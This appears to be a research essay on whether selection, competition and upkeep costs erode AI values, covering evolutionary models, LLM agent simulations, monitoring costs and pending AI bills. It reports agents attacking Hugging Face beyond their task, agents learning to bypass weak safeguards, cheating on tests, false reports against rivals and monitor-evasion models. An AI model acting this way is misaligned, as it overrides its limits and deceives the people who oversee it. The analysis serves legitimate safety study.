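Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. In each round, an agent chooses which of two seeds to plant, then meets a random farm that grows the other crop. Beer needs both crops, so if either farm refuses to trade, neither gets any. A farm with beer then decides how much to give to people and how much to invest in expansion.

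Some farms die each round and new ones replace them. A farm's chance of winning a new farm is proportional to its investment, and the new farm inherits the winner's "constitution", a short list of written principles. Selection works against sharing because, with the same amount of trade, a farm that gives away half its beer wins new farms at half the rate of one that gives away nothing.

People can't reward or penalise anyone in this game, unlike in the earlier models. The only possible protection for sharing is that each agent sees its partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade. Chassang compared four constitutions, all of which also tell the agent to avoid rotten seeds.

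| Constitution | Beer for people | Partners it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | At least 50% | None |
| Enforcer | At least 50% | Those that don't commit to giving at least 40% |
| Norm enforcer | At least 50% | Those, and any that lack a similar rule about their own partners |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | Depends on what others do | The same as a norm enforcer, but only while sharing is common |

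### Why chains of enforcement unravel

Altruists have no defence against a selfish farm, which trades as often as they do and invests more. Enforcers do better at first, because a selfish newcomer finds nobody to trade with when every other farm is an enforcer.

But an enforcer loses nothing if it stops checking its partners and keeps sharing its own beer, because no other farm requires it to check. Farms like this can become common by chance, and selfish farms can trade with them. If sharers give away half their beer, selfish farms start to spread once more than half of all farms have stopped checking.

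Adding another rule, to trade only with farms that check their partners, doesn't solve the problem, because nobody checks whether farms follow the new rule. Chassang proves that any finite chain of such rules has this weakness. A farm can drop the highest rule without losing any trade, and once farms have dropped that rule, they can drop the one below it without losing trade either.

Norm enforcers avoid this because their rule applies to itself. A farm that weakens any part of the constitution loses every norm enforcer as a partner. Suppose 1% of farms turn selfish. Norm enforcers still trade 99% of the time and invest half their beer, so they invest 0.495 on average. Selfish farms trade only with one another, so they average 0.01 and die out. Biologists and economists call a population "evolutionarily stable" if it recovers from any rare mutant in this way. However, a population of selfish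 farms is evolutionarily stable too.

### When mutations keep coming

When norm enforcers share half their beer, the selfish population is the more secure of the two stable populations. Selfish farms invest more on average than norm enforcers once they make up over a third of the population, while norm enforcers need more than two thirds to invest more than selfish farms.

"Stochastic stability" takes this difference into account. It describes where a finite population spends its time when mutations are very rare but never stop. Chassang considers N farms, of which one dies at a time, and assumes that mutations from norm enforcer to selfish are as likely as the reverse. If norm enforcers share a fraction s of their beer, the probability that a single selfish mutant's descendants take over is:

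1/(2 − s)^(N − 1)

For a single norm enforcer among selfish farms, it is:

[(1 − s)/(2 − s)]^(N − 1)

The share of time that the population spends as norm enforcers follows from these two probabilities:

(1 − s)^(N − 1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N − 1)]

With ten farms and s = 1/2, the selfish mutant takes over about once in 38 attempts and the norm enforcer once in 19,683. The second rate is 1/512 of the first, so the long-run share of norm enforcers is 1/513, or about 0.2%.

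If norm enforcers gave away only a tenth of their beer, their long-run share would be about 28%. People would then receive roughly 29 times as much beer in the long run as they would if norm enforcers gave away half, because the less demanding value would survive more often.

These figures don't show how long a takeover would take. With 100 farms and half the beer shared, a single selfish mutant would take over less than once in a hundred quadrillion attempts. If mutations were so rare that selfish farms could only spread from one mutant at a time, norm enforcement would last longer than matters in practice. It is much more likely to collapse when mutations are frequent, because selfish farms can then reach a third of the population without all descending from the same mutant.

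### Sharing only when it is safe

Norm enforcers keep sharing and refusing trades even when they are outnumbered, when doing so puts them at the greatest disadvantage. In theory, pragmatic norm enforcers behave exactly like selfish farms while they are a minority, trading with everyone and sharing nothing. Once their numbers pass one threshold, they refuse to trade with outsiders, and above a higher threshold they also start to share.

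Chassang proves that a population of pragmatic and selfish farms spends at least half its time entirely pragmatic if the first threshold is at least one half and the second is at least as high as both the first and 1/(2 − s). When s is one half, this condition means that sharing can't begin until pragmatic farms make up two thirds of the population. In a related calculation, pragmatic farms refuse outsiders from 50%, start sharing at 85% and share fully at 95%. For ten farms, his formulas then give pragmatic farms a long-run share of about 99%, compared with 0.2% for ordinary norm enforcers.

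The drawback is that people get no benefit until pragmatic farms reach 85%. A pragmatic version of the candid assistant would flatter its users as long as flatterers dominated the market, and an observer couldn't tell it from the other flatterers.

### A hundred rounds of brewing

Chassang simulated 100 farms, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna making every decision. He ran each constitution ten times for 100 rounds. All the farms started with the same constitution, and he replaced 40 of them each round. After every round, the model revised each farm's constitution to add anything it had learned, such as which seeds grew best. There was also a 25% chance for each farm that the model would rewrite one of its ten slots for principles from scratch.

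| Constitution | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

Norm enforcers gave people a larger share of the beer than simple enforcers did, but the total was smaller because they refused so many trades. The difference between the two in the amount of beer given to people was well within what chance could produce. Pragmatic norm enforcers gave people about a quarter more beer than either, though the statistical evidence for this is borderline. The four constitutions ranked in the same order when a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, ran the farms.

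Alignment declined in all four cases. Every farm started with a commitment to give people at least half its beer, or at least 30% for a pragmatic farm with a selfish partner. By the last 20 rounds, farms with the first three constitutions were delivering about 6%. The pragmatic farms gave more throughout, but their share also fell. The model weakened the promise to people, added conditions to it, or replaced it with notes about seeds. Few constitutions turned selfish all at once. Farms were still refusing many trades at the end, so people kept losing beer to enforcement after most of the sharing had stopped.

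The pragmatic constitution in the simulation also differs from the one in the theorem. It requires giving 50% when the trading partner commits to sharing and 30% otherwise, so the share never falls to zero. Its trade restrictions loosen if farms gave people less than 40% of their beer in the previous round. The result is some evidence for adjusting enforcement to circumstances, but it doesn't test the theorem directly.

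Repetition may be a simpler explanation for part of the ranking. The longer constitutions mention sharing with people several times, so a rewrite that removes one mention leaves others. Testing a constitution that repeats the promise to share but has no trade rules would show how much repetition matters.

### How much of the decline is selection?

Chassang chose high rates of death and mutation to make evolution faster and the simulation cheaper. With a 25% chance each round of rewriting one of ten slots, any particular principle has a 2.5% chance of being overwritten. At that rate, half of all lineages would lose their original promise to people within 28 rounds, even if sharing had no disadvantage. All of his treatments included selection, so comparing them can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting.

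*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) did include such a control. Populations of 20 agents solved arithmetic problems, and the researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones given altered copies of successful agents' instructions. In a market that charged agents for every unit of text they wrote, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although no rule penalised accuracy. Accuracy didn't fall when the researchers removed agents at random instead. Selection for short answers had made the agents less accurate, because working through a problem requires writing more text.

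Cooperation can also collapse when mutations are much rarer. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose AI agents played three games in which each agent can gain at the group's expense. Three language models wrote the agents' strategies under either "collective" or "selfish" instructions. In each generation, users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had scored higher. The model and the attitude each had only a 0.25% chance of changing at random.

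The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible outcome for the group and 100% for the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
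| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think small groups helped because some of them, by chance, contained only collective agents, and those groups did very well. A group of 64 almost never contains only collective agents. The agents could see how many others had cooperated but not which ones, so they could not exclude free-riders. The experiment therefore roughly models what Chassang's farms would face without enforcement.

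Cooperation does better when agents meet in pairs and can retaliate directly. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had strategies written by four models compete in populations of 12 agents. When populations started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, the cooperative ones won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. But when eight of the 12 agents started aggressive and a tenth of moves went wrong at random, aggressive agents took over in 52–77% of runs.

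### What agents can see

Chassang assumes that the farms can read one another's constitutions, which by his own account is one of his strongest assumptions. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, but a trading partner would have trouble checking that Claude had applied it to a particular decision. Chassang suggests that agents could judge one another by their past choices instead. It would be easier to judge an agent's record on beer this way than its record on candour.

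Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show how much can depend on people's ability to recognise a mutant machine, even when people stay in charge. In their model, firms run machines that first copy themselves and then use their remaining capacity to make goods for people. In a steady economy, each machine makes one copy to replace itself, but a mutant might make slightly more. People set prices and control the electricity, so they can starve a mutant of electricity if they recognise it.

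If buyers can see exactly how a machine is programmed, they can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much, and an economy that serves people well can be stable. But Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers are at all uncertain about the programming, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

The reason is that small deviations are the hardest to see. Buyers observe the number of copies, h, plus a random error of at most a, and they trust any reading that a normal machine could have produced. Even if they destroy the copies of every machine they catch, a mutant grows each generation by a factor of:

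h × G(1 + a − h)

Here G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. If errors are at most 0.1 in size and follow a triangular distribution that peaks at zero, buyers have a 12.5% chance of catching a machine that makes 1.05 copies, so its line shrinks by about 8% each generation. They have only a 0.5% chance of catching one that makes 1.01 copies, so its line grows by about 0.5% each generation.

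The theorem describes where the economy ends up, but better monitoring can greatly delay that outcome. In this example, the mutant line takes about 140 generations to double. If errors were ten times smaller, even the fastest-growing mutant would take nearly 14,000.

The result also depends on buyers accepting any reading that a normal machine could produce. If a regulator scrapped every machine with a reading above 1.09, it would lose 0.5% of the normal ones, but no mutant would outgrow the rest. Ely and Szentes consider only market prices, which don't exclude these machines because buyers in their equilibrium have no reason to suspect a machine with a plausible reading.

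Chassang's farms have the perfect view that Ely and Szentes consider unrealistic. Even so, his enforcers tolerate small deviations. They give at least 50% of their beer but accept partners that promise only 40%.

### Needing a partner

Refusing to trade punishes the other farm only if it needs a partner. A business that grew both barley and hops could brew alone and ignore everyone's constitution. Chassang accepts that agents can't police one another if production becomes heavily concentrated. He adds that a few companies could supply most of the language models while the agents built on them remained separate.

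*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general model. When AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, alignment lasts only as long as monitors, developers or customers reliably penalize misaligned variants.

Real agents may also spread ideas instead of copying themselves. Chassang discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared methods on a message board. One had recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another saw what its peers were doing, called it unethical and declined.

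Good behaviour can spread through conversation too. *You Only Align Once* (2026) placed three agents trained to cooperate among untrained ones, and the whole team came to cooperate. When untrained agents replaced the three, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, still far above the 24.8% in teams that had never included a trained agent.

### Weak safeguards and antibiotic resistance

Bacteria also pass useful genes to one another on plasmids, which can move between species and spread antibiotic resistance. Chassang's lesson from this is that a dose too low to stop ordinary bacteria can still give resistant ones an advantage, so weak treatment helps to breed resistant bacteria that stronger treatment will later have to kill.

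Weak safeguards could do the same with AI agents. An uncontained agent that repeatedly meets a weak barrier can learn to get past it and leave the method in files, prompts or code where other agents can find it. A laboratory that tests agents under poor security therefore puts everyone else at risk. Chassang recommends that developers detect misalignment early, then trace whatever the agent wrote and keep it away from other agents. He also suggests reserving some capable models for monitoring, as doctors reserve certain antibiotics, so that the agents these models may have to control haven't already adapted to them.

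The analogy to antibiotic resistance depends on how a method for defeating a safeguard spreads. Resistant bacteria pass on their resistance when they reproduce, but an agent that defeats a safeguard passes nothing on if its developer deletes its notes and doesn't train on the episode. Developers therefore have a chance, which doctors lack, to stop the method from spreading.

### Can agents be trusted to report one another?

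Bacteria can't plan, so Chassang also compares misaligned agents to insurgents hiding in a larger population. Governments fighting insurgents depend on information from civilians, and he proposes training agents to recognise and report bad behaviour in others.

Some models already report a peer's cheating. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a peer that cheated. Two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87–97% of their final reports, while the other models did so in 0–20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference.

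But an agent that can report its competitors can also lie about them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated a social media market, a chatbot contest, and a fishery, and removed any agent that another agent reported. Half the agents came from a model trained on bad advice or insecure code, neither of which had anything to do with reporting. In the market and the contest, these agents filed false reports against rivals, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others.

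In the fishery, the same badly trained agents reported mostly real offences. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, since overfishing by one agent leaves fewer fish for the rest. Their explanation is discouraging for candour, because flattery harms users and takes customers from rival assistants. A rival therefore has a reason to report an assistant for flattery whether or not the accusation is true.

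Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking each agent's reliability and increasing the penalty for each repeated false report. Their best method caught the same proportion of bad agents as the simple one but removed half as many well-behaved agents.

Punishment can also fail when nobody lies. Human groups contribute more to a shared fund when members can pay to punish one another, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that this option lowered contributions in four of the nine language models it could compare. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could punish cheats and agents that let cheats off. When researchers told the agents to be very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those that tried to stop it.

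Preventing offences may work better than punishing them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that in a simulated marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly punishments or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. The farms have no such mediator. A mediator that set aside the people's share of the beer before either farm could invest it would remove most of the advantage of being selfish, but somebody would have to run it and keep the farms from trading without it.

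## What does upkeep cost, and who pays for it?

Someone would have to pay for every part of a designed environment, including a mediator between AI agents. Developers who want to preserve an assistant's values have to replace tests that no longer catch problems, monitor models in training and in use, and train the values into each new model. They also have to respond when something goes wrong and let outsiders check their work.

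Companies have published a few figures for this upkeep, mostly in the second half of 2026 and mostly about agents that might break into computer systems. Nobody seems to have published one for keeping an assistant candid.

### The known costs

The clearest figure is for monitoring. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a system to monitor its models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. With a fixed supply of computing power, OpenAI would do about a sixth less of that work.

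The cost depends heavily on how many conversations the cheap detectors can rule out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detectors add 1% to the cost of every conversation, and that a full investigation costs five times as much as the conversation it examines. The total overhead is then 11% if 2% of conversations are investigated, and 51% if 10% are. Monitoring for flattery would probably be closer to the higher figure, because a cheap detector could easily miss praise that is wrong only because of one detail, such as a rent that is too high.

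Monitoring also takes people's time. If OpenAI's system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The numbers of people on call and false alarms aren't public.

Delays can cost a company more than the safety work itself. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lo and Zhao estimate that an AI generation lasts between three months and a year, which would make six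 weeks between about an eighth and nearly half of a generation. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

New tests are harder to budget for, because developers often learn they need one only after an old test has failed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that employees used for long tasks. It misbehaved in ways the tests before its internal release had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Employees lost the work they would otherwise have done with the model. One employee, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, said the company had taken down "a well loved system" at the expense of "internal acceleration".

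Much of this testing has to be repeated for each new model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) spends about 50 pages on the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, including evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Unchanged tests can also become less informative, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this as a limit of fixed tests, which the company supplements with monitoring and adversarial audits.

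Value training may be fairly cheap by comparison. Anthropic got its best results from a small set of advice conversations. When AI agents designed fixes for known faults, each attempt took about half an hour on one processor. But these experiments addressed only one or a few problems at a time, and the cost of writing, checking and repeating value training for a leading model isn't public.

Outside audits can also be small. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks' work by two people from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, or about six person-weeks, plus the time of the people they interviewed. They had access to OpenAI's code, interviewed about a dozen of its staff and wrote a 61-page internal report. The audit seems worth the effort, since they found several new weaknesses. But OpenAI was changing the system while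 they tested it, so an audit like this would need repeating.

Lost performance is the least certain downside of upkeep. Cheating raised pass rates by about 15 percentage points in Kouremetis's tests, so a developer who eliminated it might see scores drop by up to that much. The models would be no less capable, but a customer comparing scores might not know that. Making systems easy to monitor could also reduce real performance. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions. A developer who wants to keep using this method may have to reject training that improves performance but makes the reasoning unreadable.

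### Why oversight can die out

Other people share the benefits of upkeep without paying for it. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and Lo and Zhao ask whether natural selection would preserve the people who provide it. Their earlier results assumed that people would keep directing support to aligned AI systems. Here they divide people into two types: overseers, who pay a cost to judge AI systems, and everyone else, who supports systems at random. (Their own terms are "targeting" and "indiscriminate" humans.)

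If σ is the share of people who are overseers and s_T is their accuracy, the accuracy of human support as a whole is:

s = σ × s_T + (1 − σ)/2

In the earlier insurance example, without rewards, selection favoured some alignment only if people were right more than about 85.5% of the time. At least 71% of people must therefore be overseers if overseers never make mistakes, and at least 89% if overseers are right 90% of the time. If overseers are right only 85% of the time, selection favours no alignment even if everyone is an overseer.

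The growth advantage of overseers over other people is:

κ × V × f − c_T

Here f is the share of AI behaviour that is aligned, V is how much fully aligned AI would add to human growth, c_T is the cost of overseeing, and κ is the share of the benefit that only overseers receive. If κ is zero, everyone benefits equally but overseers are worse off than non-overseers by c_T, so oversight dies out however valuable it is.

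A private benefit helps only if enough other people already oversee. The next table uses invented values (V = 0.5 and c_T = 0.01) and assumes overseers never make mistakes.

| Share of benefit reserved for overseers (κ) | Share of people who must already be overseers |
|---|---|
| 0% | Dies out from any starting share |
| 5% | Dies out from any starting share |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 73% |

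If the share of people taking part in oversight is above the threshold in the table, oversight spreads until everyone takes part. Otherwise, oversight declines, AI systems become less aligned, and people have even less reason to oversee them. Even if overseers receive the whole benefit, the threshold is still 73%, because in this example oversight has no effect on AI systems until 71% of people take part.

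As AI gains more influence on people's lives, V rises, which lowers the threshold. Lo and Zhao show that the same starting share can die out if AI's influence grows slowly but spread to everyone if it grows quickly. Oversight that isn't worthwhile today might become so later, if enough of it survives until then.

### Five developers

Lo and Zhao's model describes human populations over many generations, so applying it to competing companies is an inference. Suppose κ is 20% and five developers each have a fifth of the influence over which systems get support. If one stops paying for oversight, participation falls to 80%, below the 83% threshold.

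When all five companies pay, 20% of AI behaviour is aligned, and each company's net benefit is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.01, or 0.09. If one stops paying, the aligned share falls to about 8% once the AI systems have adjusted. That company's net benefit drops to 0.031, about a third of what it was but still slightly more than the 0.029 each of the others gets.

A company that cared about its own results would therefore keep paying in this example, while one that cared only about beating its rivals would stop. Selection also favors stopping, because it depends on relative growth. Real developers are somewhere between the two companies, and there are few enough of them to see what the others are doing and make agreements. Indian cotton farmers who were supposed to plant refuges had a much harder problem, because each farm was too small to make a visible difference.

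The private share, κ, also varies by kind of upkeep. OpenAI gets much of the benefit when it catches an agent that might damage OpenAI's systems or attack another company. It gets much less from testing whether an assistant mentions the rent, because the main benefit goes to the woman with the bakery. I therefore expect companies to spend on security well before they spend on candour. The published costs fit this, though companies may publish more about security because people are worried about it.

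### Will competition wash out any chosen character?

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) consider the broader objection that competition will decide how AI systems behave, whatever their developers want. They use "character" to mean stable dispositions that shape how a system handles ethically significant situations. The pursuit of profit, satisfied users or military power may push every company towards a narrow range of characters, possibly sycophantic ones. Alternatively, companies may let each user choose a character. Users can also get around a character they dislike by rewriting the system's instructions, splitting up a task or retraining the model.

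MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures narrow the choice considerably but don't think the pressures determine it. Companies with very different cultures can succeed in the same market, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already have noticeably different characters. There will probably be only a few leading companies, and AI may change too fast for the market to eliminate choices that have small effects on profit.

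Suppose half of assistants are candid, and candid ones grow 2% more slowly than flattering ones each generation. The candid share would fall to a third in about 34 generations, or roughly 9 to 34 years by Lo and Zhao's estimate of a generation. At a disadvantage of 20%, it would take about three generations. This calculation counts only differences in growth, but a company that saw a flattering rival gain users could also change its own assistant in the next release.

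MacAskill and Davidson also argue that some changes bring large benefits with almost no loss of competitiveness. Their best examples involve situations, such as a constitutional crisis, that are too rare for users to choose a product by how it behaves in them. This argument is less helpful for candour, because an assistant has to decide every day whether to tell someone something unwelcome. But they also point out that people may put up with a mildly annoying habit instead of switching to another assistant. Users might therefore tolerate an assistant that raises an unwelcome subject, such as the rent, once and tactfully.

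Early choices can also change what the market rewards later. People used to AI systems with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with something unethical, but if they get used to systems that do whatever they are told, companies will build those instead. Similarly, people who have had good candid advice may come to distrust an assistant that likes all their plans. A developer might then need to bear a high cost only until expectations changed. I find this the most promising of the replies, but the same process could make people expect flattery, and many users are already used to some.

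The last reply is that governments will demand certain limits on AI once it is powerful enough, such as that it never help to overthrow them. MacAskill and Davidson want developers and governments to negotiate these limits in advance, which they call "compromise alignment". This could prevent a sudden change in what people select for in AI systems, but few governments are likely to insist on candour in everyday matters.

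These replies are good reasons to think developers have some choice, but they don't show that a chosen character would last without upkeep. MacAskill and Davidson support the replies mainly with examples and general reasoning rather than measurements.

### What companies have agreed to

OpenAI now monitors more of its training. In August, it monitored reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. By the end of October, it monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

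*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this overhead. OpenAI therefore pays for it directly, although the money ultimately comes from its customers and investors. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it had no need to, so for a time OpenAI had a cost that at least one close rival did not.

Monitoring lets staff stop a dangerous activity, but it doesn't by itself change which behaviour training rewards. OpenAI could penalise whatever its monitors flag, but this risks teaching models to hide that behaviour. The monitoring rule is also only company policy, so no outside body would automatically stop OpenAI from monitoring less.

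Agreements between companies could solve part of this problem, because a burden they all share puts none of them behind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before raising each limit. A company would then gain less from rushing past a limit before its safeguards were ready. All participants would have to delay products. But a voluntary agreement can't bind a company that refuses to join, and that company would gain the most from everyone else's restraint.

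The limits would also need a measure of ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

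Kaplan also expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. More reinforcement learning could reduce candour by selecting more strongly for pleasing whoever gives the scores.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

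The Paris Call barely changes what is rewarded, and each signatory pays for its own testing. The shared alerts are probably its most useful part, because when one company discovers a new kind of failure, the others can write a test for it without suffering the same incident first. Sharing an alert takes little extra work once a company has investigated, but it can be embarrassing, so some companies may wait for others to go first.

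### Three American bills

A law could require free-riders to contribute to upkeep. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills pending in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who checks the models | Main consequence for developers |
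|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

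The SAFE AI Act would change developers' incentives the most. Its liability rules would make a developer pay for some of the harm its models do to other people, so preventing that harm would save the developer money. In Lo and Zhao's terms, this raises κ, the private share of the benefit. The bill would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The MONITOR Act's incentive to pass is simpler, since a company that fails can't sell its model.

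Taxpayers would presumably pay for the government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act, unless Congress charged developers a fee. If developers choose and pay the independent organisations that evaluate them, strict auditors might lose business to lenient ones. The White House has already created a version of this market by giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors would be under less pressure to be lenient if a regulator assigned them, even with developers still paying.

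Smaller companies may find audits harder to afford. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, addressed this by making a developer's duties depend on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That seems reasonable if the largest developers create most of the risk, but it would leave a gap if smaller companies caught up with them.

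Companies that already pay for upkeep have a reason to want the same rules for their rivals, but they may also prefer rules that cost them little. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns.

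None of the three bills targets values like candour. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule, for example, covers harm to third parties, so it would not cover a user who loses her savings after an assistant praises her business plan. A regulator could in principle require developers to publish how often their assistants miss serious flaws in test business plans. This would give candid assistants some commercial advantage without a ban on flattery, but only if customers paid attention to the results.

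Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. That is one and a half to six generations of AI, by Lo and Zhao's estimate.

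## What happens when AI systems outgrow or rebuild their environment?

A designed environment can stop keeping AI values stable even if everyone keeps paying to maintain it. It works by offering AI systems something they need, such as help after a failure or permission to run. If they need it less over time, the same tests and rewards will have less effect. AI systems can also change the environment, and they already write much of the code that developers use to build new models.

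Lo and Zhao use their insurance model to examine the loss of dependence. In the model, a lineage that serves people grows more slowly but receives help after a shared failure.

### When AI needs less help

Suppose a lineage can also protect itself by spending some of its growth on the ability to recover without people. Selection then favours whichever protection is better value. If ζ is the amount of recovery that a lineage gets for each unit of growth it spends on self-repair, alignment is the better value when:

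ζ < (2s − 1) × h_H/c

As before, s is how accurately people direct their help, h_H is how much that help is worth and c is the cost of alignment. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people are right 95% of the time, h_H is 1 and c is 0.1, so the limit on ζ is 9. Failures happen once in 20 generations on average. When ζ is just below 9, selection favours an aligned share of about 45%, which reduces the lineage's growth by about 4.5%. When ζ is just above 9, selection favours an aligned share of zero. The lineage still gives up about 4.5% of its growth, but uses all of that for itself.

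So a small improvement in self-repair can remove the whole incentive to serve people. More accurate help makes this less likely, because the limit would be only 5 if people were right 75% of the time. If the lineage gives up nothing to be able to recover, perhaps because developers built that ability in for reliability, the favoured share falls gradually instead.

Human help can also lose its value without any new technology. If a fixed number of engineers have to repair twice as many AI systems, each system gets half as much help. In another example, people direct their help correctly 98% of the time, and selection favours an aligned share of about 48% when AI systems are scarce. That share falls to 24% when the AI population reaches half of a critical size, and to zero when it reaches the critical size.

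Whether alignment comes back depends on whether the AI population can keep growing without people. Its average growth rate per generation without them is:

p × ln(h_A) + (1 − p) × ln(m)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure, m is the number of successors in a normal generation, and h_A is the number after a failure without human help. With p = 0.05 and m = 1.5, the rate is 0.35 if h_A is 0.5, so the population eventually outgrows human help permanently. If h_A is only 0.0003, the rate is about −0.02. In that case, alignment disappears during long runs without shared failures and returns when failures shrink the population.

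Dilution matters only for help that people have to give to each system separately, unlike a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as one.

### A race decided by luck

A smaller human population could also give less help, which would weaken the incentive to serve people and might shrink the population further. In Lo and Zhao's model of this feedback, aligned AI activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it down, with both effects getting stronger as AI becomes more abundant. They assume help works like a software patch, so its value depends only on the number of people.

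In the simulation, an aligned share above 32% is enough to keep the human population growing, however abundant AI becomes. But AI systems can partly repair themselves, so selection favours a share that high only if human help is worth at least about 5.8 times as much as self-repair. If it is worth less than about 1.9 times as much, selection favours no alignment at all.

The human population starts below the higher level. While AI is scarce, the human population grows and its help becomes more valuable. But the AI population is growing too, and if AI becomes abundant before the aligned share reaches 32%, the human population starts to shrink.

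Lo and Zhao simulated this race 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the failures. People won if the aligned share passed 32%, after which human growth was secure. This happened within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. In one winning run, five failures in the first human generation slowed the AI systems' growth and gave people time. In one losing run, the AI systems had only one failure in that generation, and the aligned share eventually fell to zero.

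The 52% depends on invented parameters, so it isn't a forecast. The simulation also assumes that AI systems immediately adopt whatever mixture selection favours, but Lo and Zhao's other simulations suggest that this could take hundreds of AI generations. A population that began with a high aligned share might keep it long enough for people to win more often. Still, the runs show that the same technology and human policy can lead to opposite outcomes.

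The result changes if AI systems can't recover without people. In that case, the model doesn't let them drive the human population to zero, because they would lose the people who repair them before then. In one run without self-repair, only 20% of AI activity was aligned and the human population shrank. Each failure then did more damage to the AI population, which collapsed. The human population recovered until AI became abundant again.

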